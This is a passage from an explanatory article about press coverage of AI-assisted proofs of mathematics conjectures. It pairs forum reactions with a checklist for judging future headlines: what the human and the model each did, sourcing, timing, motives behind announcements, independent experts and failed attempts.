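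One observer said that Reddit's mathematics forum responded more warmly than it usually does to AI news. Joshua Zelinsky, who dislikes words such as "stunning" in titles, wrote that this time the word was not unreasonable. Elsewhere, a forum user celebrated a six-year-old prediction that within two years an AI would write mathematics that people in the field found interesting. Someone replied that the prediction had been qualitatively right but wrong about the numbers.

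### Questions to ask about the next headline

On 14 July, Scientific American published "ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture", this time about cycle double covers. These questions are useful for both stories and for later ones:

- **What did the person do, and what did the model do?** "Solved" can refer to choosing a problem, finding a proof or establishing that it is correct. In April, different people and programs did these things.

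- **What is the exact statement?** Look for it in the paper or on the problem's own page. A reader who relied on KOCPC would have learned the reverse of the conjecture.

- **Where did the reporter get the information?** Ten articles that quote the same interview are one source. Open the original, check for a correction, and see whether its links support the text. In July, Howlett wrote that all it took was telling the AI "not to give up" and linked those words to the April article, but Price's prompt contained no such instruction.

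- **When did the work happen?** The date of an article can be weeks or months later than the result.

- **Who announced it, and why then?** Price posted his proof on a public forum soon after the run. OpenAI timed its July announcement to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, Howlett reports. This has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, but a company launching a product has a reason to choose its most impressive result.

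- **Who says it is important?** Look for someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the model, the checking software or the problem. Noga Alon, who told Howlett that the cycle double cover conjecture had received considerable attention over the years, was commenting on another group's result.

- **How many attempts failed, and could another model have done it?** Adamczewski and Bloom add the second part to Tao's list of what announcements leave out. Unless someone tries several models on the same problem, a headline about the newest one can't show whether the ability is new.
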